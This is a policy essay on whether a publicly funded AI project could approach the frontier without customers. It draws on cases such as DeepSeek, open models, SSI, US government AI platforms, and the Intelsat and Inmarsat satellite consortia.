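Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and supported it for years while it had no product of its own. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind's best-known systems of that period learned from games of Go and from databases of protein structures, so it needed little customer data.

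OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. By 2019, it had concluded it would need billions of dollars for compute, so it set up a company that could accept investors' money and received $1 billion from Microsoft. GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI had reached the frontier without customers, but it had already given up on donations at a time when a leading training run cost a few million dollars, about a hundredth of the figure Abecassis and colleagues give for 2025.

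### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Few people outside the field had used DeepSeek's models before R1. Within days of R1's release, the company's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store.

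DeepSeek has had plenty of users since early 2025, but little income from them. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Anthropic's annualised revenue is almost 70 times as high.

The hedge fund was DeepSeek's only source of money until June 2026. That month, DeepSeek took its first outside investment, more than $7 billion, and Liang supplied enough of it to keep control, according to Dina's (2026) *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. State capital supplied 27% of a second round of $15.8 billion, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. That share is about $4.3 billion, several times the initial funding of the European Future AI Initiative. The investors include the state-controlled phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, according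 to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models that were only two months old.

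CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

and looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then rescaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

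The overall score does not show how much the gap between the models varied by test. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and at least 33 points behind on the other three.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
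| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which counters the suspicion that a US agency picked tests a Chinese model would fail. But it gave five fields equal weight and measured two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with only one test each. The gap would look smaller if mathematics and science had more weight.

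If user data mattered a lot, a developer with less of it should do worst on unfamiliar practical work and best on textbook problems. V4 Pro's results partly fit that pattern, but they would fit equally well if DeepSeek had trained towards well-known public tests, as it may have, or if both models scored too high on the easier tests for much difference to show, as they do. DeepSeek also had less compute than its American rivals, so the evaluation can't show how much of the eight-month gap comes from a lack of paying customers.

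### Whether open models are falling further behind

Many developers with modest revenue release open models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to how well such developers keep up. Researchers disagree about its size and even its direction.

On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening from about three months in October 2025. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, examines Kimi K3, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber capabilities and found the gap narrowing, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four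 months ago*.

| Source | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Best open models, cyber | 4–7 (previously 6–10) |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Best open model, cyber | 6–7 |

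The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can practise for, and scaling01 argues that the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

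Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use the same index. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points, but Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, eight points would take seven months.

The strongest case that open models are catching up comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent history into three eras, each beginning with a new kind of closed model, and measure how long open models took to match it. They conclude that the time has halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

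A developer can match an older frontier model while the gap to the newest models stays the same. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era, so a model that matched Opus 4.5 still had several newer ones ahead of it. Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

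More recent reports are inconclusive. According to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index in October. A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, expects them to remain in "perpetual catch-up", but argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack.

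A lag of four to eight months would be fairly encouraging for a public project, but the developers who achieved it did not do so alone.

### Learning from rivals' outputs and methods

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Strictly, distillation means training on the stronger model's internal probabilities, which outsiders can't see, but people now also use the word for training on answers.

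Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on R1's answers. On a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, the Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. So a smaller model can acquire much of a larger one's ability at a particular kind of task, if it is not too small.

Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Distillation could therefore offset a good part of that difference, but probably not all of it.

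Distillation also gives a developer without users some of the benefit of its rival's users. If Anthropic used customers' complaints to train Claude to explain code clearly, another developer can train a model on Claude's explanations to do the same without collecting any complaints. A small gap between DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence that user data has little value.

A public project would find it harder to learn from the outputs of leading models. The leading labs' terms forbid customers to use those outputs to train competing models, and a government laboratory could hardly ignore the terms. Labs can also keep their best models from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The project could still train on the outputs of open models whose licences allow it, but those models are some months behind the leading ones.

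Methods are easier to copy lawfully. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of DeepMind's announcement, and several labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1. But Epoch AI points out that the leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and that a follower still has to run experiments and train a new model while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a finished method.

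### Models from public and charitable funders

Governments and charities have already paid for language models, but none of those below was at the frontier when it was released. The table compares the compute used to train some of them with that of three private models. The first four figures are estimates from the usual formula, 6 × weights × training tokens. For Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The last three figures come from Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

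| Model | Funder | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi government | September 2023 | 3.8 |
| ALIA-40B | Spanish government and EU | 2025 | about 2 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Ai2, a non-profit | November 2025 | about 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Private | December 2025 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | Private | August 2025 | 66 |
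| Grok 4 | Private | July 2025 | 500 |

By this estimate, Switzerland used more compute for the final training run of Apertus than DeepSeek did for V3.2. Yet in its developers' own tests, Apertus was about level with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. By April 2026, Llama 3.1 70B was 21 months old. DeepSeek V3.2 was close in performance to OpenAI's o3, which was less than eight months old when V3.2 came out.

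The cost of the final run can't explain that difference, which is partly due to the developers' different aims. The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus wanted a model that anyone could inspect and that respected copyright, so they left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training. They also trained it on more than 1,000 languages. DeepSeek used a more efficient design, in which only part of the network processes each token, and did much more post-training for reasoning. It also had a larger budget for experiments, which use most of the compute at AI labs, according to Epoch AI.

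A lack of users is a less convincing explanation for Apertus's weaker performance. DeepSeek had few users when it built R1, and R1 was already well ahead of Apertus, which Switzerland released eight months later. User feedback might still have improved Apertus, but DeepSeek's example suggests that it could first have gained more from better methods and more post-training.

ALIA is meant to serve languages that commercial developers tend to neglect. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained it on a public machine with extra text in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. A general capability index would give little weight to performance in these languages.

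Ai2, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the OLMo models so that researchers can study every part of their development, including the training data. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years for open models. Epoch AI reports that OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens as they did. This is good evidence that a developer without customers can use its compute efficiently, although OLMo 3's training also included distillation from other models.

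Abu Dhabi could have paid for much larger models than the Emirati ones, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain their size. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, when it was one of the largest open models, and then moved to much smaller models. A university in the same city built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, on top of Alibaba's Qwen. A government with money can decide that a small specialised model, or an improved version of someone else's, serves it better than competing at the frontier.

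### Meta and xAI

Meta had advertising revenue, billions of users on its social networks and, by May 2025, about a billion monthly users of its AI assistant. Even so, its Llama 4 models, released that April, were a disappointment. Cloutier and colleagues say Llama 4 ended the momentum that R1 had given open models.

Meta then hired many researchers at very high pay and set up a new laboratory. Its closed model Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, when the best released model scored 158. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, Muse Spark was about two months behind. Meta had the money and the audience both before and after Llama 4, so changes in its staff and management more likely explain its recovery.

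Users are still useful, but requests for birthday messages on WhatsApp are little help in training an assistant to repair software. Anthropic had far fewer users than Meta, but it concentrated on programmers, who pay more and whose work gives clearer feedback. A public project should therefore care more about which tasks its users bring than about how many users it has.

Elon Musk's xAI had the social network X and enough money to build some of the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. DeepSeek V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored 146 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, xAI used its compute much less efficiently than DeepSeek, though DeepSeek could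 also learn from the models released in between.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to being a well-funded developer at today's frontier with no users, a description that fits none of the developers discussed so far. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until they had built it.

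In 2025, investors put $2 billion into SSI at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no revenue or product, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). By August 2026, it had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a large stake in July, which SSI said would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year.

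SSI's investors are betting on future sales, so the company has only postponed its need for revenue. A government could wait as long and would not need a return, but it would have to keep funding the project for years without customers or published results to judge it by. SSI's investors could rely on Sutskever's record at OpenAI, and few public projects could recruit someone with a comparable record.

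In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that larger labs outspent SSI on research by less than it seemed, because they use much of their compute to serve customers and much of their staff to build products. Although SSI was meant to avoid products, he also said that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, partly because superintelligence might take longer than expected and partly because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. The second reason concerns the public's understanding more than user feedback.

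SSI published no research in its first two years. In August 2026, an investor said SSI planned to release its first model that month. Another investor, whose firm has a stake in SSI, praised a new model he had just tried but did not name it. As of 26 August, SSI had not shown a model publicly, so outsiders could not measure how far it was from the frontier.

A strong first model from SSI would show that a lab can get near today's frontier without customers' money or data. A weak one would be harder to interpret, because SSI has far less money than Anthropic or OpenAI and is pursuing its own approach to research, and either could be the cause. The other cases are also hard to interpret, because there are about ten of them and they differ in money, users, staff, aims and access to stronger models at once. They can refute a claim that revenue or a large audience is always necessary or always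 enough, but a government can't use them to estimate how many months it would lose by having neither.

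## Government and scientific use as a substitute for customers

A government employs many people who spend their workdays writing, searching, calculating and programming, so a public project would have potential users even if it never opened to the public. These employees could give most of the feedback that customers give, from ratings to deleted code, but they would provide little evidence that anyone would choose the product over a rival.

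### Government assistants today

The largest example is GenAI.mil, a platform that has given Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models since December 2025. According to Harper (2026), 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and roughly 500,000 used it almost every day. Staff use it for back-office work, such as drafting reports to Congress (Hale, 2026) and searching a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents (CDAO, 2026).

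Officials have given conflicting counts of GenAI.mil users. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a weekly figure higher than the 1.7 million total that another official had just given. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). That seems unlikely, because 1.3 million users had sent about 57 million prompts by late May, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). This averages about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or 350,000 prompts a day across all users.

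OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, 600 times as many as even the highest count for GenAI.mil.

Before GenAI.mil, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and they relied largely on models built in-house. The platform now offers Google's Gemini and military versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If a public project's model is worse than what private labs sell, officials may not use it much. But the Pentagon's technology chief also blamed unclear rules for the earlier lack of interest, so better models probably explain only part of the growth in use.

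Civilian agencies have a smaller platform called USAi. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, launched it in August 2025 with chat, code generation and document summaries. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), mainly to test models before adopting them more widely. Agencies can compare models from different vendors and track staff use on dashboards (GSA, 2025).

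USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of use, as Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. An agency that keeps paying gives some evidence that the service is worth its price, which free use can't provide. GSA is also standardising the platform's automatic usage records, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Standard records could let a developer compare the same kind of task across agencies.

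In Britain, 20,000 officials tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the last three months of 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). These estimates are better evidence that the officials liked the assistant than that they got more done.

### How much officials could teach a model

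GenAI.mil's 350,000 prompts a day could contain a good deal of feedback. In the WildChat conversations, 26.5% of messages were second attempts with feedback added, though not all such feedback is useful for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and about 48% passed. If officials complain as often and as usefully, the Pentagon's staff would produce

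350,000 × 0.265 × 0.48 ≈ 44,500

generally useful corrections a day. Tencent's main experiments with code completion used 50,000 examples, and Kleine Buening and colleagues improved a small model with 14,000 conversations. A frontier model would presumably need more, but a government could collect enough for experiments like these within days.

The mix of tasks is a harder problem. Suppose a developer needs 300 examples of one kind of request to judge how well its model handles them. If one prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, GenAI.mil would supply enough examples in about three months. But if officials never make such requests at work, ten times as many officials wouldn't help.

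Jackson and colleagues see some value in a narrow group of users, because training on one organisation's interactions can adapt a model to that organisation's work. A government can also ask for better feedback than customers usually give. It could have tax officials spend an hour a week correcting a model's answers about tax and explaining each correction. The model might learn more about tax from a few thousand officials doing this than from millions of thumbs-up clicks.

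However, government approval is slow. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* announced OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon in February 2026, but staff did not get it until the end of August. FedScoop describes approval processes at civilian agencies that also take months. If every new version needed approval, a public project couldn't update its model every five hours, as Cursor does.

Running models for officials also takes chips away from research. The Pentagon's chief AI officer says the department doesn't have enough computing capacity and should use models no larger than each task requires. Using smaller models would save money, but the largest model, which the project would most want to improve, would get less use.

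### Who can use the records

A White House budget office memo of April 2025 restricts private labs from training on the government's work, and GSA wrote a contract clause partly to enforce it. An early draft of the clause barred vendors from training language models on government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. It also required vendors to get written permission before using improvements made for the government in their commercial products (Fox Rothschild, 2026).

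The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal how the government works, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Companies that provide hosting or support may have government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, thinks the government is still struggling to protect sensitive information without making the products worse. (The clause applies to GSA's contracts, and the Pentagon may have other terms for GenAI.mil.)

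Under such rules, private labs gain little training data from officials, however many use the labs' models. A public project inside government might be allowed to use the same records, but they contain answers from Gemini or ChatGPT, and the labs' terms forbid customers to train competing models on those answers. The project could keep the officials' requests and generate new answers with its own model. To learn how officials react to the new answers, it would have to offer its model on the platform. USAi seems well suited to this because agencies already use it to compare models.

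Secrecy would keep the project from using some of the most valuable records. The Pentagon plans to offer frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. A model trained on classified requests might repeat them, so the government would probably have to classify the model as well. An international project would have even more trouble, because each member would worry about what the others could learn from its officials' questions.

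Record-keeping rules can also leave a developer without usage logs to learn from. The National Archives lets agencies use some AI without creating official records, according to a FedScoop headline, and an agency can usually delete material that isn't an official record once nobody needs it. A developer that wanted the logs would have to arrange for agencies to keep them.

### The Genesis Mission

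A government can also reach scientists as users without selling anything. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the US Energy Department to speed up research with AI. It aims to build a national platform that connects the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. More than a dozen federal agencies have since joined.

In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD promised $1 billion and $500 million respectively, and OpenAI promised $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

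The government's own funding for research teams is much smaller than the companies' pledge. One funding call offered $293 million, about an eighth as much, though this excludes the department's spending on its laboratories and supercomputers. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply. More companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits.

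Even $2.4 billion would pay for only about three weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter spending rate. Credits also cost the companies less than face value, and scientists who get used to the companies' tools may become customers.

The Genesis Mission could give the private labs more experience of scientific work than it gives the government. FedScoop's report does not cover who will keep the usage data. If scientists use Claude on Anthropic's terms for business customers, Anthropic can learn from their complaints but can't train new models on their work. If the government wanted the consortium to help a future public project, it would need contracts that let it keep the scientists' requests, their corrections and the results of any experiments that followed.

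Experimental results could be the most useful feedback, because they can show that an answer was wrong even when the scientist liked it. But they come slowly. If an experiment takes six weeks, Cursor could complete about 200 training cycles in that time. The White House has announced public investment in autonomous laboratories, where robots run experiments with little human help. These could shorten the wait in fields such as chemistry, but probably not for clinical trials.

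### Paid experts and simulated work

A developer can also buy human judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe how about 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked the outputs of GPT-3. The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score, and if two answers have scores a and b, the first should win with probability

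1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)).

The reward model can then score millions of new answers that no person has read, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score higher. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Yet most of the requests in that experiment came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors could replace users as judges, but the users still showed which tasks people wanted done. A public project would have to get its tasks from officials, scientists or volunteers, or ask experts to invent them.

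A project with a $30 billion grant could easily afford experts to judge its model's answers. A thousand specialists at $200,000 a year would cost $200 million, less than 1% of the grant. If each judged 20 answers a day for 220 days, they would produce 4.4 million judgments a year. They could correct a medical explanation that an ordinary user would have accepted, but their judgments would not show whether a patient would understand the explanation or ask a follow-up question.

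In a simulated work environment, a model practises whole tasks on a copy of the software people use, and a program checks the result. Cursor trains its coding model mostly this way. A government could build environments from its own closed cases. For example, it could give a model the file from an old permit application and reward it for reaching the decision that officials made. The model would practise work that private labs rarely see, but it would also learn to repeat the officials' mistakes, so experts would need to review a sample of the cases first.

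Another model can simulate a user who complains, changes their mind or asks for more detail, though Cursor finds people harder to simulate than computers. A simulated user has only the knowledge and habits that its developer and underlying model supply, so it is useful for practising familiar problems but unlikely to reveal new ones.

### Checkable answers and the mathematics of 2026

Some tasks need no human judge at all. A program can run code to see whether it works, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. The developer can let a model try a problem many times, keep the successes and train on them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

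1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Without a reliable checker, the developer would have little idea which of the 300 answers was right.

A model can produce many scientific results without being released. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

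ChatGPT's users can't have contributed much to these proofs directly, because hardly any of them could have told whether a proof was correct. This is good evidence that a developer can reach the frontier of mathematics without feedback from the public, but not that it can do so without revenue, because OpenAI had billions of dollars to spend on the work.

Automatic checking still had gaps. Only about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026), and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Lean also can't verify that the statement it checks is the one mathematicians care about, so a person has to read the statement.

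Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A public project that relied on automatic checking would probably have the same imbalance, or a worse one.

However, the chasm is a reason to doubt how useful user feedback is. The private labs have it too, even though hundreds of millions of users bring them open-ended tasks every day. Either that feedback is too noisy to close the gap, or the labs have not yet worked out how to use it. A public project without customers would lack user feedback, which has so far improved AI's open-ended work less than automatic checking has improved its mathematics.

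### Which abilities each substitute could support

| Substitute | Could support | Would leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' daily use | Drafting, policy search, office programming | Personal advice, consumer tasks, work with children |
| Scientists' use | Data analysis, planning experiments | Skills whose results take months or years to appear |
| Paid experts | Law, medicine, clear explanation | Tasks that nobody thought to commission |
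| Simulated work environments | Long tasks with a definite result, such as repairing software | Working out what a vague instruction meant |
| Simulated users | Familiar complaints, longer conversations | Unexpected wants and behaviour |
| Automatic checking | Mathematics, code, formal logic | Taste, tact, deciding which problem to solve |

The weaknesses in the last column matter most for a general assistant. To overcome them, the project would need the public to use the assistant, and would then have to respect users' privacy rights.

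## Intelsat and Inmarsat, intergovernmental bodies that sold services

A public project could also sell access to its models, as private labs do. Governments have owned businesses together before. Intelsat, founded in 1964, sold satellite links for international telephone calls and television. Inmarsat, founded in 1979, sold satellite communications to ships. Both earned money for years before their members privatized them, Inmarsat in 1999 and Intelsat in 2001.

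### How Intelsat made money

The INTELSAT agreement, which set the organisation's permanent rules, made it the main objective to provide satellite capacity "on a commercial basis". Each member government chose a signatory, usually its national telephone company or telecommunications agency, to invest in Intelsat and buy capacity from it. Under the rules that GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) describes, a signatory that bought 5% of the capacity put in about 5% of the capital and received about 5% of the profits. If it sat on the board, it also had about 5% of the votes there. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the US government for Congress.)

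Intelsat bought its satellites from private manufacturers. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), early members could expect contracts for their own industries in proportion to their investment, but only if price and quality were competitive. They also had free access to the inventions and technical data that came out of the work.

According to Johnson (1988) in *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*, Intelsat's revenue in 1987 was $519 million, or roughly $1.5 billion in today's money. Full-time telephone and data circuits brought in 82% of it, and television and other services brought in the rest. Intelsat aimed to earn enough to cover its running costs, the wear on its satellites and a 14% return on its members' investment.

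That return is weaker evidence of commercial success than it looks, because the owners were also the main customers. Suppose Intelsat has costs of $400 million and charges $500 million, and one member accounts for 10% of both use and investment. The member pays $50 million and gets $10 million back as profit, so the service costs it $40 million. If Intelsat doubles its prices, the member pays $100 million and gets $60 million back, which again leaves a cost of $40 million. Intelsat could therefore report a higher profit without its members being any better off. (The match between use and investment was only approximate, and Intelsat also served about 60 countries and territories that were not members.)

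### A telephone call from New York to Paris

Intelsat sold wholesale and had no product for consumers. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) uses a call between the United States and France to illustrate this. If the caller was a customer of AT&T, the largest American telephone company, the call and the money for it went through these steps:

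1. The caller dialled a number in Paris and paid AT&T for the call.
2. AT&T paid COMSAT, the American signatory, for its half of a satellite circuit. No other company could buy Intelsat capacity directly for resale in the United States.
3. COMSAT paid Intelsat, which relayed the call through a satellite.
4. The French signatory paid Intelsat for the other half of the circuit and connected the call to the telephone in Paris.

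A price comparison by Alpha Lyracom (1991), a rival satellite company, shows what the second and third steps cost. Intelsat charged $390 a month for a voice circuit, which COMSAT resold for $610. If the circuit carried calls for five hours a day, COMSAT's price came to about 7 cents a minute.

Most of what callers paid went to other companies. In *INTELSAT*, a 1980s defence of the organisation, Pelton puts Intelsat's charge at 8% or less of the customer's price for a complete circuit. GAO cites an analysis that found signatories added large markups, on top of the return they earned on their investment. If Intelsat's charge was 8% of the customer's price, raising it by 10% would have added less than 1% to the bill, so the carriers could have passed the increase on without losing many calls.

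Some countries later let customers buy wholesale capacity directly from Intelsat. By 1998, about 94 countries outside the United States allowed this direct access, according to the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator.

### The early record and COMSAT's role

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the first Intelsat agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

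By the late 1970s, satellites carried about two-thirds of all transoceanic communications, according to COMSAT. A call from New York to London cost $5 or less by then, down from $12 before Early Bird. Pelton counts 12 cuts in Intelsat's own charges in its first two decades, which left them at about a twentieth of their original level after inflation. The organisation did this with fewer than 600 staff. By 1996, it had 139 member countries and 24 satellites.

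COMSAT managed the system for the first 15 years. Congress had created COMSAT as a private company in 1962, after a dispute within the government over whether satellites should be publicly or privately owned. Telephone companies and other carriers received half the shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of the 15 directors. The company raised $200 million from its first share sale, and investors wanted more shares than it offered.

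COMSAT was the natural manager because the United States was well ahead in satellite technology, and the company had ordered Early Bird before the other countries signed. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control for a limited time, in return for a promise to renegotiate.

The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic. The rules guaranteed that its vote would never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed at least 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, 8.5% was enough if members had not agreed after 60 days. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the American vote to 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. COMSAT remained the largest investor, with 19% by 1996.

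A group of governments can hire a private company to run a technical project and later take over the management, as Intelsat's members did. Their handover was easier than one at an AI lab would be. Intelsat got its designs from outside manufacturers, which would still sell to it whoever was in charge, whereas researchers who might leave hold much of an AI lab's knowledge.

### Inmarsat and safety at sea

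Inmarsat began with a public duty. The International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, decided in 1973 that ships needed a satellite system, partly to call for help. Governments agreed a treaty in 1976, and the service opened in 1982, according to IMSO, the intergovernmental body that now supervises satellite safety services for ships.

Inmarsat's business followed Intelsat's pattern. Members invested according to their use of the system, and Inmarsat bought its equipment from companies. COMSAT reported that it bought four satellites from GE Astrospace for $350 million. Inmarsat sold capacity at cost to the operators of ground stations, who set the prices that ships paid. Most of these operators belonged to signatories, many of which sat on Inmarsat's council. Sagar (1998), one of Inmarsat's own lawyers, concedes in the history *The Privatization of Inmarsat* that this created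 a conflict of interest, since the council also set the wholesale price.

Inmarsat had what Sagar calls an "assured maritime market". It was the only global provider of mobile satellite communications, and the international convention on safety at sea named its system as meeting the requirements for distress calls. Revenue grew steadily in the 1980s, and members paid for new satellites with little complaint. Inmarsat also began to serve aircraft and vehicles, though ships still accounted for 70% of its business in 1996.

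The members stopped agreeing in the early 1990s, when Inmarsat planned a satellite service for handheld telephones, a riskier market in which it would compete with private systems such as Iridium. Each member was supposed to contribute in proportion to its share, but some refused. Those that mainly served ships had little interest in telephones for use on land. Others thought the risk was too great, especially because they had unlimited liability for Inmarsat's debts. The rules also prevented Inmarsat from raising the money from outside investors.

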